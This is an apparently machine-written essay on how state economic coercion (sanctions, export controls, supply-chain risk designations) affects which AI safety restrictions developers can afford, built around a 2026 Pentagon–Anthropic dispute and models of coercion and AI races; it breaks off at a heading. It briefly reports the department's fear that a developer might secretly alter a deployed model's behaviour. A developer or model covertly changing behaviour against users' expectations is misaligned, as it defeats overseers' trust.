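# How state economic coercion affects which safety restrictions AI developers can afford

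## What governments can withhold from an AI developer, and what a safety restriction costs

A safety restriction is a limit that an AI developer sets on what its models do, who may use them or for what purposes. It becomes a safety norm once several developers keep it or others expect them to. Governments can make these restrictions expensive through economic coercion, which means threatening or imposing commercial losses until a developer changes its conduct. They have this power because they buy AI systems, license exports and decide whose products their contractors may use.

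In early 2026, the U.S. Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency.

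The department had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company that refuses a customer normally loses only that customer, but how much Anthropic stood to lose over the same two restrictions depended mostly on how many other customers the government could take away.

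### The instruments

A government's mildest option is to buy from someone else, and the California court treated the department's right to do that as undisputed. Formal measures go further by also stopping others from dealing with the developer.

A primary sanction bans people and companies under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction from dealing with a target. *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (Gordon, 2025) explains that US sanctions bind US persons and EU sanctions bind EU persons. The target therefore keeps its other trading partners, and its loss can shrink as it finds new ones. A secondary sanction penalizes third parties, usually foreign, for dealing with a target. The US Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020, for instance, threatens to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they do significant business with sanctioned officials. Governments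 use such threats sparingly. Gordon notes that by November 2024 the US Treasury had not named any bank under that act.

Secondary pressure is a broader term for any measure, foreign or domestic, that acts on a target by threatening those who do business with it. Hegseth used it on 27 February, when he publicly declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The California court could not find the power to impose such a ban in the procurement statute used for the designation.

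Export controls restrict supply. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations that it reasonably believes are acting, or pose a significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. An entity listing means that suppliers need a licence to provide the organisation with controlled goods or technology. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to add or remove. The rule lets a listed organisation ask for removal in writing, although Commerce suspended the current wording of that provision until 9 November 2026.

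BIS can also restrict a single exporter by sending it an is-informed letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a named export, even if the product previously needed none. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes these letters in *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, before its general rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Under a rule in the Federal Register (2008), goods already in transit must stop too. An AI developer might receive a letter itself, or might not get the chips it ordered because its supplier received one.

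A supply-chain risk designation is a US procurement finding that excludes a supplier from covered government systems, including as a subcontractor. The Pentagon used two statutes in the U.S. Code against Anthropic. Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, allows the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of a military service to exclude a supplier from national security systems, but only to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, gives a related power to the head of any executive agency.

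The law firm A&O Shearman, in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, interprets section 4713 as restricting contractors' own work more than section 3252 does. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Government lawyers agreed that a contractor could use the tool under a general licence to write software for a defence system without breaching the section 3252 designation, but an aggressive reading of section 4713 could forbid this. Section 4713's standard clause also requires contractors to report any use of the excluded product within three business days of finding it, and to submit a mitigation plan within ten.

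Exclusion from a national market bars a product from sale or use there, whoever the customer is. US rules on connected vehicles come close to this. Under the section *“Is-informed” notices* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a carmaker or hardware importer that it needs specific authorisation for an activity that the rules might otherwise prohibit.

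| Instrument | Who must obey | What the target loses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sanction | People and companies under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction | Trade and finance with them | The state lifts it or removes the target from its list |
| Secondary sanction | People and companies in the sanctioning state, who must shun the penalised third party | Partners that fear the same penalty | The state lifts it; third parties can avoid it by dropping the target |
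| Entity listing | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the items in the entry | Unlicensed supply of those items | The committee removes or changes the entry |
| Export licence requirement set by an is-informed letter | The company that receives the letter | The sale, for the exporter; the goods, for its customer | BIS grants a licence or drops the requirement |
| Supply-chain risk designation, section 3252 | Defence buyers, and their contractors on national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts on those systems | The department withdraws it or a court sets it aside |
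| Supply-chain risk designation, section 4713 | The agency that invokes it, and contractors performing its covered contracts | A wider range of information technology work for that agency | The agency withdraws it, or a court rules against it on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Exclusion from a national market | Importers, sellers and sometimes users in the country | Every customer there | The state authorises the product or lifts the ban |

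The 60-day limit comes from the U.S. Code's *Judicial review procedures*, which closes almost every other route to court for a section 4713 action.

The losses can exceed what any of these rules require because of overcompliance, in which companies avoid legal dealings out of caution or fear of penalties. Verdier, in *Sanctions Overcompliance*, describes three forms. A bank may drop all business with a target when the law bans only part of it, refuse customers who are not targets, or follow another country's sanctions that do not bind it. Verdier considers this a rational response to unclear rules and unpredictable enforcement. The penalties are also large enough to make a bank careful. US agencies had collected more than $15 billion from financial institutions for sanctions violations when Secretary of State John Kerry urged European banks to resume business with Iran in 2016, and Gordon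 reports that few did. Private companies likewise began moving away from Anthropic's tools within days of Secretary of War Hegseth's announcement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors would not lose defence work for using Anthropic on other jobs. Some of the companies that left may have been overcautious, but others may have believed what Hegseth had written.

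### Where a restriction sits

Whether a government can get rid of a restriction by signing a different contract depends on where the developer has put it.

Some restrictions are contract terms that limit how customers use a model. Anthropic's usage policy lists applications that customers agree to avoid, and its terms already varied by customer before the dispute. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but still prohibited the two contested uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this policy "purely contractual". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. A new contract removes such a restriction immediately, without any change to the model.

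Other restrictions are behaviour trained into the model. Developers train models to follow human values and intentions more reliably, so a model may decline a request even when the contract permits it. According to the undisputed evidence before the California court, a deployed copy of Claude is static, and Anthropic cannot alter it, patch it like ordinary software or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers then test before anyone uses it. A government that objects to trained behaviour therefore has to either buy a rival's model or persuade the developer to build another version.

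Limits on release or access determine who gets a model, which version they get, and what safeguards run alongside it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a project to deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it later extended access to government partners. The commercial Claude runs with software that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov, the line of models for national security users, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this difference in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. An access agreement is usually enough to lift such a limit, without retraining if a suitable version exists. But the developer has to provide the model, and a government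 cannot get it by contracting with a different company.

The Anthropic dispute began over two contract terms but moved from one of these categories to another. In court the department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance, regardless of the department's contractual rights. The California judge took this as a concession that signing the clause on 27 February would not have spared the company. A federal appeals court in Washington took the fear more seriously, and its majority held in September that the department had reasonably feared manipulation of Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer cannot settle a dispute by giving up a contract term if the government's real worry is the model's design.

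### What a restriction costs, what it earns, and when a developer can afford it

Lost sales are the easiest cost to see. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model to serve the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted the company with doubts about staying. Anthropic estimated that its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients could fall by 50 to 100 percent. These are a litigant's own estimates of its harm, and they assume that the full set of measures stands. In an April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit called the exact amount unclear, citing a public statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected.

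The costs of engineering and delay are harder to estimate. The developer has to train the model to follow the restriction, build the safeguards and maintain separate versions for customers on different terms. A developer that holds a model back for more testing, or offers it only to selected users, also gives its competitors time to sell their own.

Safety restrictions can also benefit a developer. The most direct benefit is customer trust, and the D.C. Circuit cited evidence that Anthropic's refusal had benefited it commercially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the app store. It is unclear whether this burst of publicity will last as long as the loss of a contract. A restriction may also help a developer hire and keep staff. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case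 warning that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. The brief suggests that some people in the field care how such disputes end, but it is not evidence that any of them chose an employer for its restrictions. A restriction may also reduce liability. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a developer that refuses a use is less exposed when a model fails at it.

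A developer can afford a safety restriction if it is able and willing to bear the loss that comes with keeping it. Its ability depends on its cash, chips and customers, and its willingness depends on what it values. Anthropic, for example, told the court that dropping its two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Two developers facing the same loss may therefore behave differently. A refusal is more informative than a concession, because a company that keeps refusing as the losses arrive has shown that it can afford the restriction despite those losses, while a company that gives way may have had no real choice or may never have valued the restriction much.

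### Foreign targets and domestic suppliers

Most sanctions target foreign states or companies, so they are limited as evidence about how a government treats its own supplier. BIS describes the Entity List as a list of foreign persons. Before March 2026, the United States had never imposed a supply-chain risk designation on an American company, according to specialists cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

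An American company can sue to enforce its constitutional rights to free speech and due process. Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court ruled in its favour in August 2026 on the section 3252 designation and the public directives, but the Washington court upheld the section 4713 designation in September by two votes to one. By 20 November the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. Some foreign companies can also sue. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics maker, challenged a US ban on investment in its shares, and the Biden administration later took it off the list of companies covered by the ban. The difference between American and foreign companies is therefore one of degree, but a target that can get a court to suspend a measure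 within weeks has much less reason to give in quickly.

Being domestic also has disadvantages, because a domestic supplier's staff, assets and many of its customers are within the sanctioning state's reach, whereas a sanctioned foreign company can look for partners outside it. The government can also do more to a domestic supplier than withhold business. Hegseth's alternative threat was to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

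Another difference favours the government. A state that sanctions a foreign company is regulating other people's trade with it, but a state dealing with its own supplier is also a customer, with ordinary reasons to care about what it buys. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. The Washington court made a similar point in April, when it declined to make the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor during a conflict. This is a good argument for the Pentagon's freedom to stop using Claude, but a much weaker one for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic, since a contractor's unrelated use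 of Claude creates no uncertainty for the Pentagon's own operations.

The sanctions evidence should therefore carry over better to a target's business partners than to the target itself. Banks, cloud providers and defence contractors all have to guess how far a government will go in punishing them for a business relationship, and they are probably about as cautious whether the target is foreign or domestic. The target's own decision about whether to give way is less comparable, because a domestic developer can go to court and has fewer other places to do business.

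## Formal models of when a threat makes a restriction unaffordable

A developer under threat has to compare what it may lose by keeping a safety restriction with what it would lose by dropping it. The rule below illustrates one way to make that comparison, using invented numbers.

Let G be the developer's yearly revenue from the government, and C its yearly revenue from other customers that the government can also pressure. Let k be the share of C that leaves, and p the chance that the government imposes the penalty and the courts let it stand. D is the yearly cost of dropping the restriction. It covers lost trust, departing staff and extra liability, as well as whatever the developer would pay to keep the restriction for its own sake. The developer keeps the restriction if

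*p*(*G* + *kC*) < *D*

Suppose a developer has G = $0.1 billion, C = $10 billion, p = 0.5 and D = $0.2 billion. If only the government stops buying, the expected loss is $0.05 billion, which is less than D, so the developer keeps its restriction. If customers worth 5 percent of C also leave, the possible loss grows to $0.6 billion and the expected loss to $0.3 billion, which is more than D, so the developer drops the restriction. The decision changes when k, the share of its other exposed business that the developer would lose, passes 3 percent.

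Courts affect the decision by changing p, the chance of a lasting penalty. If k is 5 percent, the developer would keep the restriction as long as it put p below one in three. Litigation helps less when customers leave before a judge rules, as some of Anthropic's did. If they leave at once and stay away, a win in court saves only the government contract. The expected loss is then pG + kC, and the developer would drop the restriction once k reached 1.5 percent.

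The rule also assumes that dropping the restriction ends the threat, which was doubtful in Anthropic's case. If dropping it only lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2, then with k at 5 percent the developer saves 0.3 × $0.6 billion, or $0.18 billion. That is less than D, so the developer should keep the restriction after all. A government that wants a concession therefore has to convince the developer that conceding will end the threat.

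The rule is also crude because it counts lost revenue rather than the lost profit on that revenue, and because it uses the average loss. A company that could not survive losing $0.6 billion might give way even if the penalty were unlikely.

### Where a dominant state's power comes from

The size of k depends on what the government can take away from other businesses. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this power for a dominant state that demands something costly of a foreign firm and threatens to cut off inputs the state controls. The firm can comply and keep the inputs, or refuse and use substitutes. It complies as long as the demand costs less than the profit it would lose without the inputs, and that potential loss is the state's power over the firm. The affordability rule makes the same comparison for a single developer, with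 D as the cost of the demand and p(G + kC) as the expected cost of refusing.

A state can increase its power by making its own inputs more attractive or the substitutes worse. Economies of scale often weaken the substitutes without any effort by the state. A payment system is more useful when more banks belong to it, so a bank that loses access to the dominant system can turn only to small, inferior ones. Clayton and colleagues show that the state then pushes foreign firms to rely on its system more than is efficient, because this keeps the alternatives weak.

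*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, explains why the state also gains by joining threats across unrelated relationships. In their model, a firm buys from several suppliers and can cheat any of them by not paying. If each supplier punishes only its own losses, a firm that cheats one supplier loses only that supplier. If the state gets the suppliers to act together, a firm that cheats one loses them all. The firm then has much more reason to pay, so suppliers can trust it with larger orders, and the state can demand a concession in return. Clayton and colleagues prove that the state never does worse by joining every threat it can.

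Secondary sanctions make one business relationship depend on giving up another. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from a sanctioned client and $100 million from its dollar business. It will drop the client, even if its own country's law permits the dealings. Hegseth's declaration about Anthropic similarly made a contractor's military work depend on whose AI it used elsewhere.

That declaration differed from the joint threats in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, which create value for a firm by making it more trustworthy and let the state take a share of that value. A contractor that had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon gained nothing from the threat. Its position is closer to that of the firms in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, where the threat only makes the firm worse off if it refuses. In both models, however, the state gets the most power by threatening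 to withdraw everything it can, whatever the dispute is about.

### Why the last few percent of control matter most

A state's power rises faster than its share of an input. Clayton and colleagues measure it with a standard tool of trade economics, a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how readily buyers switch between suppliers. With σ = 5, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price cuts relative purchases from it by about 5 percent. If the state withdraws suppliers that account for a share ω of the spending on a basket of foreign inputs, the cost of that basket rises by a factor of

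(1 / (1 − *ω*))^(1 / (*σ* − 1))

The price index raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each supplier's share of spending equals its term's share of that sum, so removing suppliers with a combined share ω leaves 1 − ω of the sum. Raising 1 − ω to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the factor above.

In the table below, σ = 5 is illustrative, and the other two elasticities are the ones Clayton and colleagues use for goods and for financial services.

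| Share of spending lost | Cost factor, σ = 5 | Goods, σ = 6 | Financial services, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.15 | 2.43 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 1.38 | 7.87 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 1.58 | 19.1 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 2.51 | 367 |

With σ = 5, losing a supplier that accounts for half the spending raises the cost by 19 percent, and losing one that accounts for 99 percent of it more than triples the cost. Financial services are much harder to replace, so a fall in the state's control from 90 to 80 percent more than halves the factor by which a cutoff multiplies the cost. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services a country uses. They conclude that a rival provider with only a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. With so small a share, the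 rival would have little power of its own over that economy.

The cost factors overstate the damage to a firm that can buy from domestic suppliers or that spends little on the input. They may also understate the damage, because Clayton and colleagues hold prices constant and look at the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases. A developer whose chips stop arriving during a training run has had no such time, and if many developers turned to the same remaining supplier, that supplier would probably charge more.

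The formula is about inputs, so it applies better to an is-informed letter sent to a chip company than to a cancelled contract. If a developer buys 99 percent of its chips from suppliers under one state's control and σ = 5, moving another 9 percent of its chip spending to an independent source would cut the cost factor from 3.16 to 1.78. This small change in purchasing would make the developer much more secure, provided that an independent source exists and its chips are good enough.

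### When a state gains by limiting itself

Countries that anticipate coercion can avoid becoming dependent. In the simplest version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the dominant state takes everything that a country gains from using its financial services, so the country has no reason to depend on them. Each country bans the services and builds its own, and the state loses all its power. The state does better if it can commit to taking only a small, fixed share of the gains, because other countries then keep enough to make the services worth using. Clayton and colleagues offer such a commitment as one interpretation of bodies like the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, whose rules also restrain the powerful countries behind them.

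The complete breakdown depends on strong assumptions. In the more general model, countries only tend to move away from what the state controls. But the same reasoning applies to government suppliers. A developer that expects every contract to be used as leverage against it has reason to avoid government work, or to look for customers the government can't reach. If the courts hold the Pentagon to section 3252's requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available, that limit may protect the Pentagon's current suppliers and help it attract new ones.

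A domestic developer, however, has fewer ways to escape pressure than a foreign country does, so the US government could probably apply more pressure before its suppliers left. If the government limited itself in this way, it could still buy elsewhere.

### Pressing firms one at a time

A government can pressure a group as a whole or its members separately. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two approaches, using the example of US pressure on a small European country to give up technology from the Chinese company Huawei. The technology is more useful to each firm when other firms use it too.

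Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry earns 10 from Huawei's technology if every firm uses it, that a firm that keeps using it when the others stop earns at a rate of only 4, and that the industry earns 5 from American goods. A firm that faces the threat alone expects the others to give in, so it compares 4 with 5 and gives in too. The country's government can keep the whole industry on Huawei's technology, so it compares 10 with 5 and refuses.

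But the government is also vulnerable, because the United States can threaten all of the country's industries at once. If another industry earns 6 from American goods, the country would lose 11 by refusing and 10 by complying, so it complies. Clayton and colleagues find that the dominant state prefers to press firms when it already has a strong hold over them, or when each firm's benefit depends heavily on what the others do. It prefers to press the government when its hold is mainly over another industry, or when the technology harms it greatly.

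AI developers are in the same position as these firms if a safety norm gets easier to keep as more of them keep it. Each developer that gives in then makes refusal more expensive for the rest, and a government can get them to give in one at a time. A joint commitment would help them resist, but it might also let the government use all its leverage in a single negotiation.

The effect could also run in the opposite direction. Each time a developer drops its restriction, customers who want a restrictive developer have fewer to choose from, so the last one might earn more from its restriction. In an equivalent case, Clayton and colleagues expect the dominant state to lose power over the remaining firms. Nobody knows which effect is stronger among AI developers. The few leading developers are also each large enough to see that their own concessions affect the others, while the firms in the model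 are too small to take this into account.

### The permissive supplier

A government has less need to coerce a developer if it can find even one permissive supplier, meaning a qualified supplier that accepts uses its rivals refuse. Suppose that five qualified rivals each independently accept the contested use with probability 0.3. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. The government therefore has about an 83 percent chance of finding a supplier, even though each rival is more likely to refuse than to accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar problem in AI development, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

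The government's chance of finding a permissive supplier rises with the number of qualified rivals, from 51 percent with two to 97 percent with ten. With five rivals, that chance falls below half only if each is less than 13 percent likely to accept.

Real developers' decisions are linked, because they face the same government, compete for the same staff and watch each other. If all five rivals followed one leader, the chance that at least one accepts would be 30 percent. In a less extreme case, suppose public opinion is hostile half the time, and each rival accepts with probability 0.1 when it is hostile and 0.5 when it isn't. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one accepts is 69 percent. Links between decisions can also help the government, because every refusal leaves a larger reward for whoever accepts. If rivals respond to this strongly enough, the chance can approach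 100 percent. So if we know only that the average rival is 30 percent likely to accept, the chance that at least one does could be anywhere between 30 and 100 percent.

A permissive supplier also affects whether the original developer can justify its restriction. Suppose that half of the $0.2 billion in D was the value the developer put on preventing the use. If there is an 83 percent chance that a rival will provide it anyway, that half is worth only about $0.017 billion. D falls to $0.117 billion, and the share of customers whose departure would change the decision falls from 3 to about 1.3 percent. D doesn't fall for a developer that refuses because it doesn't want to take part, whatever others do.

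A lead in capability gives a restrictive developer some protection. If prices are equal, the government loses by switching to a permissive rival as long as the developer's lead is worth more to it than the uses the developer forbids. Suppose the developer's model would be worth $500 million a year to the government without the restriction and $450 million with it, while the best permissive rival's model is worth $420 million. Switching would cost the government $30 million a year. If the rival improves its model enough to be worth $460 million, the government would gain $10 million a year by switching.

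A developer's lead over its competitors makes it harder to replace, but may also make coercion more likely. A government with no good alternative has more to gain from forcing a change than one that can buy from another developer. Hegseth would have had little reason to threaten to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions if the department could easily have replaced it.

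### What models of AI races add

Race models treat the choice between safety and speed as part of a contest. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

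If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it doesn't overtake, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no greater than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 when enmity is 1.

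If coercion costs a leading developer with restrictive policies the revenue it would have spent on research and chips, its lead shrinks, and it may have to cut back on precautions that the government never objected to.

Competition from more teams usually increases the risk of disaster. In the version of the model where no team knows anyone's capability, and capability and risk-taking matter about equally, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5. Five such teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites newer work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed. A government that encourages new permissive suppliers may therefore affect safety well beyond the use in dispute.

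When the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent with two teams, and from 80 to 83 percent with five. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Each firm can stop advancing its technology, and once the risk is high enough, each would like to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the percentage gain in profit from advancing has fallen to the rate of disaster. If they learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, they may race until disaster strikes. They always race until disaster if each sufficiently doubts that its rival is rational.

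The two results differ because a firm has reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close behind, but reason to stop when it learns that the rival has stopped. But Fudenberg and Koh find that with a middling level of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. By analogy, rivals can match a published safety restriction more easily than one in a confidential contract, though they may still hesitate if they think a government will soon force its removal.

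### When punishing unsafe developers goes too far

Governments can also use penalties to make developers safer. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but risks losing everything it has gained. When the prize for finishing first is very large, the outcome depends on how large this risk is. The thresholds below assume s = 1.5.

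| Risk to an unsafe developer | What is best for the developers as a group | What spreads without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| Between 0.33 and 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

In the model, safe developers can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but they lose some of their own speed. This is useful in the middle range of risk, where strong punishment reduces unsafe development even if the punisher loses as much speed as the target. If the risk is below 0.33, however, very efficient punishment suppresses fast development that would have left the group better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoids this problem, though it usually does less to reduce unsafe development in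 the middle range. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

Another option is to punish unsafe development only when the developer has voluntarily committed to safety. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe development in the middle range without causing over-regulation where the risk is low. It would fit a system in which developers write their own safety policies and a regulator enforces them.

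Small penalties may achieve little. In the earlier baseline model from *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe developer may be caught in any round. Han and colleagues report that making a caught developer forfeit that round's payoff doesn't change their results, because only relative speed and the risk of disaster matter in a short race for a large prize.

The thresholds for over-regulation are somewhat suspect because the model treats what is best for the developers as "best for the group". It assumes that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains and harms nobody else. If unsafe AI also hurts the public, punishment is justified at some risks below 0.33. In addition, the punishers in the model are rival developers, while a government has other powers and motives.

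The same formulas can roughly illustrate the opposite case, in which pressure falls on safe developers, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If pressure slows safe developers by a fifth and leaves unsafe ones alone, the risk above which safe development spreads without help rises from 0.78 to 0.82. This modest rise narrows the range of risks at which safe development spreads on its own. The illustration applies to the Pentagon dispute only if the restrictions at stake reduce the risk of disaster, a premise the government would not accept.

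### What nobody has measured

These models show which quantities matter, but most of the numbers in them are assumptions. Laboratory experiments fill only part of the gap. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a race game became more willing to make unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on AI models playing the same kind of game, in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Such experiments can show how players respond to a 50 percent advantage in speed, but not how much speed, if any, a real developer gains by skipping a safety test.

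| Quantity | What is missing |
|---|---|
| p, the chance that a penalty lasts | A record of similar cases; the two courts that ruled on Anthropic's designations reached opposite results |
| k, the share of exposed customers that leaves | A measured rate for AI customers; studies of sanctions cover other industries |
| D, the cost of dropping a restriction | Any direct measure; a refusal suggests only that D exceeds the expected loss |
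| σ, how easily buyers switch between AI models or chips | Estimates for these markets; Clayton and colleagues use broad figures for goods and finance |
| Rivals' willingness to accept a contested use | The odds for each rival, and how far one decision affects the next |
| s, the speed gained by skipping precautions | Evidence from real development projects |
| The risk of disaster, and how much a restriction lowers it | Enough experience to estimate either |
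| e, the enmity between developers | An agreed way to measure it |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. This makes it hard to say what a government loses by pushing a developer to drop a restriction, or gains by pushing it to add one.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It sets out that view in payoff tables, where only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to be trusted, not their size. It then argues that the ranking is wrong too, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than people think. If this argument is right, some developers could have more room for caution than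 the race models imply.

Of these quantities, k is probably the easiest to learn about. Banks, traders and manufacturers have often had to decide whether to drop a business partner that a government was targeting, and researchers have counted how many dropped the partner.

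## Statistical studies and field experiments on how third parties respond to sanctions

Sanctions on foreign states are the best-documented form of economic coercion, but researchers still disagree about how often they work. Most later studies start from a count by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who judged 40 of 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990, about a third, successful. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. Of the other 35, he thought force had settled 18, directly or indirectly. He found no evidence that the target had made the concession in 8, did not count 6 as economic sanctions, and considered 3 indeterminate.

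Pape asked only whether sanctions alone can make a government give up a political aim. He left out trade disputes, where he accepted that economic pressure can be useful. Elliott defended the original count, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of the original study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), extended the analysis to 174 cases.

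### Threats that governments never carry out

These counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed. A target that would rather give in than face sanctions has good reason to do so before they start, so imposed sanctions fall mostly on targets that have decided to hold out. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) found only five cases in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data that ended at the threat stage. Such cases are hard to find because the target doesn't want to advertise that it yielded, and the government that made the threat may not want to embarrass an ally.

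Drezner therefore studied 195 disputes in which the United States threatened economic penalties over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. US procedures in these areas make threats explicit, so researchers can count them. He counted a case as a success only if the target did what it had promised.

| Subject of the dispute | Threat only: cases | Threat only: success | Sanctions imposed: cases | Sanctions imposed: success |
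|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Looking only at the 60 imposed sanctions would leave out 90 of the 115 successes and put the success rate at 42 percent instead of the overall 59 percent.

The advantage of threats is smaller in a broader dataset. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases, including 567 in which nobody carried out the threat. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of all cases, or 38 percent of those with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these rates to 41 and 56 percent. Of the 576 successes under this wider definition, 262 came before any sanctions were imposed. The success rate was 46 percent for cases that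 stopped at a threat and 37 percent for those in which sanctions were imposed.

Even these figures leave out private threats and any concessions a target makes before anyone threatens it. The figures may also be biased in the other direction because, as Drezner points out, governments may not bother to make threats they expect to fail.

Quiet compliance is also hard to observe among AI developers. Anthropic refused the government's terms and sued, which left a detailed court record. A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic and quietly accepted the terms would leave almost no trace, even though the coercion would clearly have worked.

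### Fining one firm to frighten others

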